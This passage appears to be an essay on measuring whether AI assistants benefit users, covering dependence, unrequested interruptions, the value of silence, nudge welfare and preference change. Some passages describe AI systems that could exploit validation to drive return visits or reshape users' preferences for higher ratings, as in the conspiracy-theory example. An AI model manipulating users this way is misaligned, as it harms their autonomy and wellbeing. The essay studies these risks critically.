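Return visits are less informative if earlier visits themselves affect people's wish to return. The experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which people rated AI support above a human's only if they had asked for the AI, suggest that earlier visits do have this effect. Participants said whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Preference for the AI grew even among people who had originally asked for a human.

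Five minutes with a stranger is a weak substitute for talking to a friend, and people may change their minds again the next day. Shi and colleagues ran a longer trial with OpenAI that addresses the second problem. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, on topics that depended on their randomly assigned group. Before and after the trial, they answered separately whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human to discuss personal issues, so they could say yes to both.

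| Daily conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| On any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Not personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Personal conversations shifted people's stated preferences from humans towards AI, while impersonal ones barely changed them. The groups differed more at the start than chance would usually produce, perhaps because the analysis left out more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences. Regression to the mean can't explain the main result, because it would have lowered the personal group's high starting figure.

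A changed preference may reflect dependence, or people may simply have learned that the AI was better company than they expected. Whether the change is good for them is a separate question. The measurement problem is that a month of use can create some of the demand that a developer would then count as proof of quality. Users whose AI validated their feelings more often were also more likely to prefer AI afterwards. This is only a correlation, since people who share more troubles receive more validation, but a system trained to increase return visits could learn to exploit it.

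*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports other results from the same trial, including its measures of loneliness and emotional dependence. According to the summary in Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less with other people. Those who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence, but these associations were very small. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led to longer use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so even the overall changes may have had other causes.

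Guingrich and Graziano's own trial did have a comparison group. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, they found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or the effect on relationships. The chatbot group felt more desire for company after one and two weeks, but not after three. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so the results are evidence against large effects but don't rule out small ones.

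Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, while 22% of the chatbot users had kept chatting. This is evidence that companion chatbots aren't habit-forming for everyone who tries them, although the participants hadn't sought out a companion, and people who do may respond differently. A return rate is also a poor measure of benefit by itself. The rate for word games was almost three times as high, but neither activity had made a detectable difference to people's social lives.

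Time spent is just as ambiguous. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, but with lower well-being among people who used the service mainly for companionship. The survey can't establish cause, but a developer who tried to maximise time spent would treat more use as a success in both groups.

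### Measures that are harder to inflate

The most direct remedy is to build the removal test into a trial. A developer could randomly assign new users to three groups. One never gets the assistant, one gets it and keeps it, and one gets it for six months and then goes without it for two. During those two months, the difference between the second group and the first shows how much the assistant helps people who have it, and the difference between the third and the first shows how past use affects people who no longer have it. For the harmful assistant in the opening example, these differences would be +$20 and −$20 a month.

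The developer should tell users about the pause in advance and leave urgent warnings switched on. Some people will prepare for it, which makes dependence look milder, although people who can prepare are less dependent than those who can't. Existing products rarely have a comparable group of people who never used them, so a trial that takes the product away from current users, like the one that paid ChatGPT users to give up AI, can measure only the effect of stopping.

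A cheaper option is to test people's unaided performance. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this at a Turkish high school, in an experiment they published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand students practised mathematics with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. They then took an exam on the same material without AI. Compared with students who had no AI, the results were:

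| | During practice | In the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | About the same |

Anyone who judged the standard chatbot by the practice sessions would have called it a success. Surveying the students wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because those who used the chatbot didn't think they had learned less. The tutoring version avoided this harm, but its large advantage in practice didn't carry over to the exam either.

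Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). Those who learned a new software library with an AI's help averaged 50% on a quiz taken without AI, while those who learned it unassisted averaged 67%. Both experiments concern skills that people were trying to acquire, so they don't show that using AI for other tasks does harm. The developer of a budgeting assistant could adapt the method by asking random samples of users and of people still waiting for access to plan a made-up month of bills on their own.

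Developers of assistants that people talk to about their lives should also track users' contact with other people. Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI could encourage users in emotional conversations to reach out to someone. Counting how often it does so would be a poor measure, since the assistant could add the same sentence to every reply. Developers should instead ask users whom they turned to the last time something went wrong, and compare the answers with those of a randomly assigned control group. They should not rely on this measure alone, because less contact isn't always a loss, for example if a user has stopped asking a hostile relative for advice.

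Finally, a developer can count successful endings. A user who leaves the budgeting assistant because the savings plan now runs by itself looks the same in the activity log as one who leaves in irritation. To tell them apart, the developer could record each user's goal at the start and check some months later whether everyone, including those who have left, has reached theirs. The teaching assistant in the earlier example would do well on this measure and badly on a count of visits. For the budgeting assistant, bank records are a better source than a survey if users have agreed to share them. The developer should compare randomly assigned groups to avoid self-selection.

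### When coming back is a good sign

Developers can fairly reply that people return to things that are good for them. Someone who uses a map app every day has probably found that it gets them to the right place. Return visits are good evidence here because the user soon sees whether the advice worked, can easily try something else, and would have needed directions whether or not the app existed. The ratings of Claude conversations partly support this reply, since people gave lower ratings when they recognised that they had acted against their own values. Return visits are weaker evidence when results take years, as with advice about a marriage, or when the assistant creates the worry that brings people back.

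Much reliance is harmless. Glasses leave people's eyesight as it would have been without them. Map apps may do worse on the removal test, because people who always follow directions may never learn the streets, but few would give up the app to gain that knowledge. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them, or act on those judgements.

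By that standard, a user who lets the budgeting assistant add up the bills has lost nothing important, provided the assistant is reliable and replaceable, but one who can no longer decide whether a purchase is worthwhile without asking has lost something that another app wouldn't restore. The removal test can detect both losses, but someone still has to decide which matters, and the user is usually the best person to ask.

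Developers can still use ratings and visits, but these work better as warnings of problems than as targets. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a sudden fall in visits may reveal a broken feature within hours. A developer can investigate every fall in these numbers without training the assistant, or choosing between versions of it, to raise them.

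## Unwanted interventions and changed preferences

A changed decision shows only that the assistant influenced the user, not that it helped. Suppose the budgeting assistant shows the savings goal at 11:40 and the user gives up the $90 shoes. The log records $90 saved. But if the user could afford the shoes and would have valued them at $120, the prompt left them $30 worse off.

Overreach means intervening where the person did not want it, or beyond what the person would endorse. Unlike a false alarm, which is a mistake about the facts, overreach can happen even when the assistant has every fact right. A user may know exactly how a pair of shoes will affect the month's budget and still want them, and people are entitled to make some decisions badly. Similarly, someone who asked for help with late-night shopping hasn't asked for an opinion on a birthday present for their brother.

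### Interruptions nobody asked for

Counting only the prompts people acted on misses the attention the other prompts took and any resentment they caused. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied an assistant that offered programmers unrequested suggestions for improving their code. They recorded 229 interruptions as fifteen professionals used it for five days of ordinary work. Developers opened 52% of the suggestions that appeared after they had committed (saved) finished work. They opened 31% and dismissed 62% of those that appeared just after they had turned down an edit by the AI. One developer said these suggestions felt "like advertisement".

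Timing clearly matters, although opening a suggestion doesn't show that it improved the code. Developers also took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy an unrequested suggestion, compared with 101 seconds when they had asked for help. Kuo and colleagues interpret this as a gain in efficiency. But the figures cover only suggestions that developers used, so they omit the time lost to the rest. Developers may also ask for help with harder problems, which could explain part of the difference.

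The number of machines in active use fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth, while the rate at which people opened suggestions hardly changed. The researchers take the steady rate as a sign that the suggestions kept their value, but it could also stay steady while irritation grows. Suppose 100 people start using the budgeting assistant. Half like the prompts and act on 60% of them, and half dislike them and act on 20%, so the overall rate is 40%. A month later, 40 of the people who dislike the prompts have left. The other 10 now act on 15%, and those who like the prompts act on 45%. The overall rate among the remaining 60 users is still 40%, although both groups respond less than before.

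People can also keep using an assistant but stop cooperating with it. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2025) gave 12 graduate students an agent that started a planning conversation every morning and a review every evening for 14 days. All 336 scheduled conversations took place, but some students resisted the agent's suggestions or disengaged during them, which a count of check-ins would not have shown.

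Part of the discomfort seems to come from getting help unasked, whatever its quality. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten people playing a game with an AI helper complained about its interruptions, but they rarely objected to what it told them. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments in which 761 and 571 participants imagined using AI help at work. Unrequested help made people feel less competent and independent, and those who felt this more were less willing to accept it. Offering help and waiting for permission was about as threatening as providing it automatically. Participants were reacting to a written scenario, and people may get used to a real assistant.

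In other studies, people responded more favorably to unprompted help. People browsing a content feed in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) rated the acceptability of an AI's unprompted suggestions 5.61 out of 7, and felt about as much in control as people who had to start the conversation themselves. The AI waited until they had scrolled past about 20 items and changed nothing unless they clicked. Participants in *ProAgent* (2025) liked concrete suggestions, such as where to eat, but 90% of the 20 people had never used such an assistant before, so novelty may partly explain their response. Unrequested help is therefore not always overreach, but all of these studies were small, brief or based on imagined situations, and none establishes whether the interruptions left people better off.

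Several studies also couldn't connect what people felt with what they did. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) ran a companion that started conversations with nine colleagues for a month. Asked whether they would miss talking to it, the colleagues gave an average answer only 24% of the way up the scale. Because the questionnaire was anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether the people who ignored the companion's messages were the ones who disliked them.

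### Giving silence a score

When an assistant rightly stays silent, nothing happens that a developer could count as a success. A developer who counts useful prompts will therefore tend to choose an assistant that prompts too often. Developers can correct for this by treating silence as an action with its own value. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives an early method. It assigns a value to each of four outcomes: acting or staying silent when the person wants help, and acting or staying silent when the person doesn't. The assistant acts only if acting has the higher expected value.

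Suppose a prompt is worth $10 to a user who wants to be stopped and costs $2 in annoyance to one who doesn't, while silence is worth $0 to both. If p is the probability that the user wants to be stopped, a prompt is worth

10p − 2(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above one in six. If the annoyance costs $5 instead, the threshold rises to one in three.

Now suppose users want to be stopped at 20 of 100 checkouts. The table compares three policies:

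| Policy | Wanted prompts | Unwanted prompts | Correct decisions | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prompt | 20 | 80 | 20 | $40 |
| Never prompt | 0 | 0 | 80 | $0 |
| Prompt selectively | 16 | 14 | 82 | $132 |

Counting wanted prompts favours an assistant that interrupts everyone. If we count correct decisions instead, an assistant that never interrupts scores almost as well as one that interrupts selectively, even though it helps nobody. Of the three measures, only total value distinguishes sensibly between all three assistants.

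Benchmarks for AI assistants have the second problem. In the test data that *Why2Speak* (2026) uses, the assistant should speak at only about 13% of decision points, so a system that never spoke would be right about 87% of the time. *Speak When You See It* (2026) reports that a system that never speaks scores 43.6 on another benchmark. *Omni-Life* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring speech and silence separately. It uses 290 videos in which the assistant should speak at some point and 110 in which it should say nothing. It also counts unwanted responses per minute of time when the assistant should be quiet, and gives a system no credit for silence if it crashes.

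An assistant that decides not to act should sometimes tell the user. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from actions they shouldn't take, and counts it as a failure if an agent refrains without telling the user. Giving full credit for refraining silently would raise one model's score by 24 percentage points and change the ranking of the 17 models. The stricter rule makes sense when the user has given the agent a task, because a user who asked it to pay a bill and hears nothing may assume the bill was paid. That reason doesn't apply to a savings prompt, because the user isn't waiting for one.

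These benchmarks rely on labels that specify when the assistant should speak. With real users, a micro-randomised trial can estimate the value of silence, which is the effect of a prompt with the sign reversed. But the outcome has to include the user's annoyance, which savings don't measure. Once a week, the developer could pick a few checkouts at random, including silent ones, and ask the user whether a prompt would have been welcome. The weekly schedule keeps the questions from becoming another interruption.

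### What people would pay for an intervention

Economists put benefits and annoyance on one scale by measuring what people would pay to receive an intervention or to avoid it. Allcott and Kessler did this in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (2019) for home energy reports, which are letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. A nudge is an intervention meant to change behaviour without changing prices or removing options.

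According to *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, J-PAL's summary of the study, a New York utility randomly assigned 19,929 households to get the reports or not. After a winter of reports, recipients chose between options such as a $10 cheque, or a $9 cheque and another year of reports. A household that chose the $9 cheque valued another year of reports at $1 or more. Other choices let households give up money to stop the reports. The utility acted on the answers, which gave people a reason to be honest.

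On average, households would pay about $2.80 for another year of reports. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34% preferred not to receive them even for free. When the survey included a reminder that the reports compared people with their neighbours, the average fell by $0.69. Heavy energy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

An evaluation based only on energy savings would have missed about $2.10 per household in money, time, discomfort and psychological burden. After accounting for these, the cost of the reports, and effects on pollution and the utility's profits, Allcott and Kessler estimated that society gained $0.77 per household. Leaving out the $2.10 would have raised that estimate to $2.87, or 3.7 times as much. Across all such programmes, the overstatement might total $620 million. The researchers also calculated that sending the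 reports only to suitable households would double the gain.

The budgeting assistant's developer could copy the method. After a month of prompts, the developer would ask a random sample of users to choose between another month of prompts plus a $4 credit and a month without prompts plus a $5 credit, and to make similar choices with other credit amounts.

### The same average effect on the wrong people

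An intervention can push average behaviour in the right direction and still do harm if it mainly affects people who were already choosing well. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, show how to account for this. Suppose one user overvalues late-night purchases by $20 and another values them correctly. A larger error leads to more mistaken purchases, and each does more damage, so economists often treat the loss as proportional to the square of the error. All three prompts below lower what users are willing to pay by $10 on average:

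| Prompt | First user's error | Second user's error | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$20 | $0 | 400 |
| Affects both equally | +$10 | −$10 | 200 |
| Affects only the first user | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Affects only the second user | +$20 | −$20 | 800 |

The last prompt doubles the loss. It persuades a careful person to give up things worth buying and leaves the impulsive one unmoved.

Allcott and colleagues tested real labels in two online experiments. Fuel-economy labels lowered what people would pay to lease the less efficient of two cars by $59 a year, as intended. If everyone had responded equally, the labels would have produced a gain of $4.36 per car per year. But responses varied widely and had little to do with who was making a mistake, so the estimated effect was a loss of $0.07.

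In the other experiment, graphic health warnings reduced demand for sugary drinks more than nutrition labels. But the graphic warnings' effect was almost three times smaller among people who said they definitely drank more than they should. Participants said they would pay about $1 to avoid the graphic warnings on a 12-pack and about $2 to have the nutrition label. If the trial had reported only average demand, the graphic warning would have looked like the better choice.

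The estimates of overall gains and losses are imprecise, the car leases were hypothetical, and the researchers don't expect their exact figures to apply elsewhere. But the general point is well supported and applies directly to savings prompts. A developer should find out whether the prompts mostly affect people who regret their spending or people who were already careful.

### Biased prices

Willingness to pay can be misleading because people may judge an intervention with the same bias it is meant to correct. Suppose the $90 shoes will turn out to be worth $60 to the user, who at 11:40 p.m. thinks they are worth $120. A prompt that prevents the purchase leaves the user $30 better off, but the user expects to be $30 worse off and would pay to avoid the prompt. The people whom prompts help most may therefore be willing to pay the least for them.

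Allcott and Kessler partly answer this objection by asking only people who had already received the reports for a year. These people knew from experience how the reports made them feel, but not how much energy they would have used without them, so the missing counterfactual affects prices as well as opinions. In the car experiment, the researchers could measure bias separately by calculating fuel costs from each person's annual mileage, but nobody can calculate the true value of a pair of shoes this way.

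Income also affects the answers, since a richer user can offer more for the same benefit. Timing matters too, because the same person might pay $5 for the prompts at breakfast and $5 to be rid of them at midnight. A developer who uses either price has decided which of the two preferences to count as the user's.

### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose a standard for such cases. A nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", not as judged by its designer. The economist Robert Sugden examined this standard in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* In a later reply, Sugden (2017) maintained that the book switches between two interpretations of it. He also doubts that people have true preferences hidden beneath their mistakes, because nobody has an independent way to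 tell which choices are mistakes.

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, concedes that the title phrase is ambiguous and separates three kinds of case. In the first, people already know what they want, and the nudge helps them get it. In the second, the nudge helps them overcome a self-control problem. In the third, people would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. Sunstein gives the example of Mary, who is happy with a cheap health plan if it is the default and equally happy with a different plan if that is the default (quoted in Collins (2018), *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*).

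Mary's contentment can't show which default to choose. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), a summary of the debate, Sugden replies that if a person's preferences depend on the context, they can't determine which context is best. This objection is strong in Mary's case but weaker for a user who set a savings goal one morning and asked the assistant for a reminder at night, because that user has already said which judgement should prevail. The developer still shouldn't assume that everyone who shops at night would say the same.

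### When advice changes the person who judges it

Career advice can change what someone wants from life, including the standard by which they later judge the advice. For example, Lena, an accountant, wants to become a nurse. An assistant talks her out of it, and a year later she is a contented accountant who finds the old plan silly. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An assistant talks him into it, and he finds he dislikes the life. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapted Derek's case from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

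| Who judges | Lena, talked out of nursing | Derek, talked into poetry |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | Harmed | Helped |
| Later self | Helped | Harmed |
| Both, if they agree | No benefit established | No benefit established |
| Informed ideal self | Depends on what she would want with full knowledge | Depends on what he would want with full knowledge |

If an intervention is judged by the person's earlier preferences, the assistant can't improve its score by changing the person's mind afterwards. But people often change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that follows a user's initial preferences and so keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user might otherwise have come to question. This standard also doesn't prevent an assistant from changing people. Derek initially wants to become a poet, so an assistant judged by that preference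 would score well by helping him become one, even though becoming a poet turns him against poetry.

The later self knows more about how things turned out, but relying on its judgment lets an assistant earn approval by making people easier to please. In another of the paper's examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who would hate this at first but would come to love it. If Bob rates each step as he feels at the time, the first step scores −100 and each later one +100. The total is positive from the third step onwards, so an AI that maximises it will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Ordinary user ratings can create a similar incentive because people give them as their preferences change. In the trial by Shi and colleagues, preferences changed in this way when a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more likely to prefer an AI for discussing personal issues.

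Requiring both selves to agree rules out these cases. In Carroll and colleagues' precise version of this requirement, every self that the person might become must rate the assistant's policy at least as highly as inaction. Persuading Lena to stay in accountancy fails this test. Arranging for her to spend a day with a nurse might pass, since she could welcome the experience whichever career she chose. However, often only inaction passes, which leaves someone who asked for career advice without help.

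The last option is to ask what the person would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. This works for simple errors. If Lena believes that nurses earn twice what they actually earn, she would probably endorse being corrected. It works less well when the person doesn't know what living a certain life is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a first child, both teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about. Nobody can fully inform the person before such an experience, and afterwards the person judges it by different values. A developer who claims to know what an ideal Lena would want may be substituting their own values for hers.

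Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including versions of all four above, and find that each either risks encouraging undesirable influence or makes the assistant too cautious. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that everyone's preferences are known. The result is more worrying because real developers also have to find out what people want.

A trial can at least measure how far an assistant changes preferences. Preferences also change on their own, so the effect is the difference between what people want after the intervention and what they would have wanted without it. Suppose researchers randomly assign career advice among people who want to change jobs. A year later, 60% of those without the advice still want to change jobs, compared with 35% of those who received it, so the advice lowered the share by 25 percentage points. Equal life satisfaction in the two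 groups wouldn't show that the advice was harmless, because the groups may now judge their lives by different standards.

The developer should record what people want before they get the advice, and judge the results by those wishes as well as by their later ones. Less debt and better sleep would probably count as improvements by both standards. Where the two judgements conflict, the developer can report that the advice changed people, but shouldn't count the change as a benefit.

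### Measuring whether people endorse an intervention

The simplest protection is to let users set goals and limits in advance. A user might ask for prompts only after 10 p.m., only for purchases over $50, and never about gifts. The developer can then count every prompt that breaks these limits, whether or not the user acted on it. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that tried to cancel subscriptions for users while the company tried to keep the customer. Whether the company's tactics worked depended on whether one sentence in the user's instructions ruled out offers in advance. But broad instructions can backfire. Telling agents not to bother the user lowered the scores of both models tested by 4 percentage points.

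Limits also need to be easy to change, so that a user's earlier choices don't bind them after their preferences change. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) warns developers against treating every dismissal as a permanent preference or every accepted suggestion as a benefit. The opposite mistake is to treat a refusal as an invitation. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes a companion app called Miru that treats an unanswered message as a reason to send another greeting, so a user who ignores it to get some peace may get more messages.

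Users should also agree to any randomisation. During set-up, the assistant can explain that it will stay silent on some randomly chosen nights to find out whether its prompts help, but that it will still give urgent warnings. Anyone who refuses should get the settings they want. The results will apply only to people who agreed, who may be more tolerant of interruptions than those who refused.

A delayed question about regret gives people time to see how a decision turned out. It has to cover purchases that users made and purchases they gave up, after prompts and after silence. Suppose the developer asks a week after 500 prompted checkouts and 500 silent ones:

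| | After a prompt | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Regretted buying | 35 | 60 |
| Regretted not buying | 45 | 10 |
| Total regrets | 80 | 70 |

The prompts prevented 25 regretted purchases but caused 35 regretted refusals. A developer who questioned only the buyers would have seen a clear success. However, asking people whether they regret a decision relies on their preferences after the prompt, so it can't detect whether the prompt changed what they regret.

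Opt-out rates are useful mainly when they are high. The households that didn't want energy reports would have kept receiving them unless they contacted the utility. In an earlier version of the paper, Allcott and Kessler call inertia "extremely powerful" in this setting. A low opt-out rate may therefore mean only that the opt-out setting is hard to find. The rate should also count people who deleted the app instead of changing a setting.

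The developer also has to hear from people who declined the assistant, stopped using it or ignored the survey. Allcott and Kessler followed up by post and phone to check whether households that hadn't answered valued the reports differently, and the phone script offered people a cheque of up to $10 for about two minutes of their time. If 60 of 100 users answer and 48 of them welcome the prompts, the approval rate is 80% among those who answered, but it could be anywhere from 48% to 88% among all 100. Getting answers from half of the 40 missing users would cut that range from 40 percentage points to 20.
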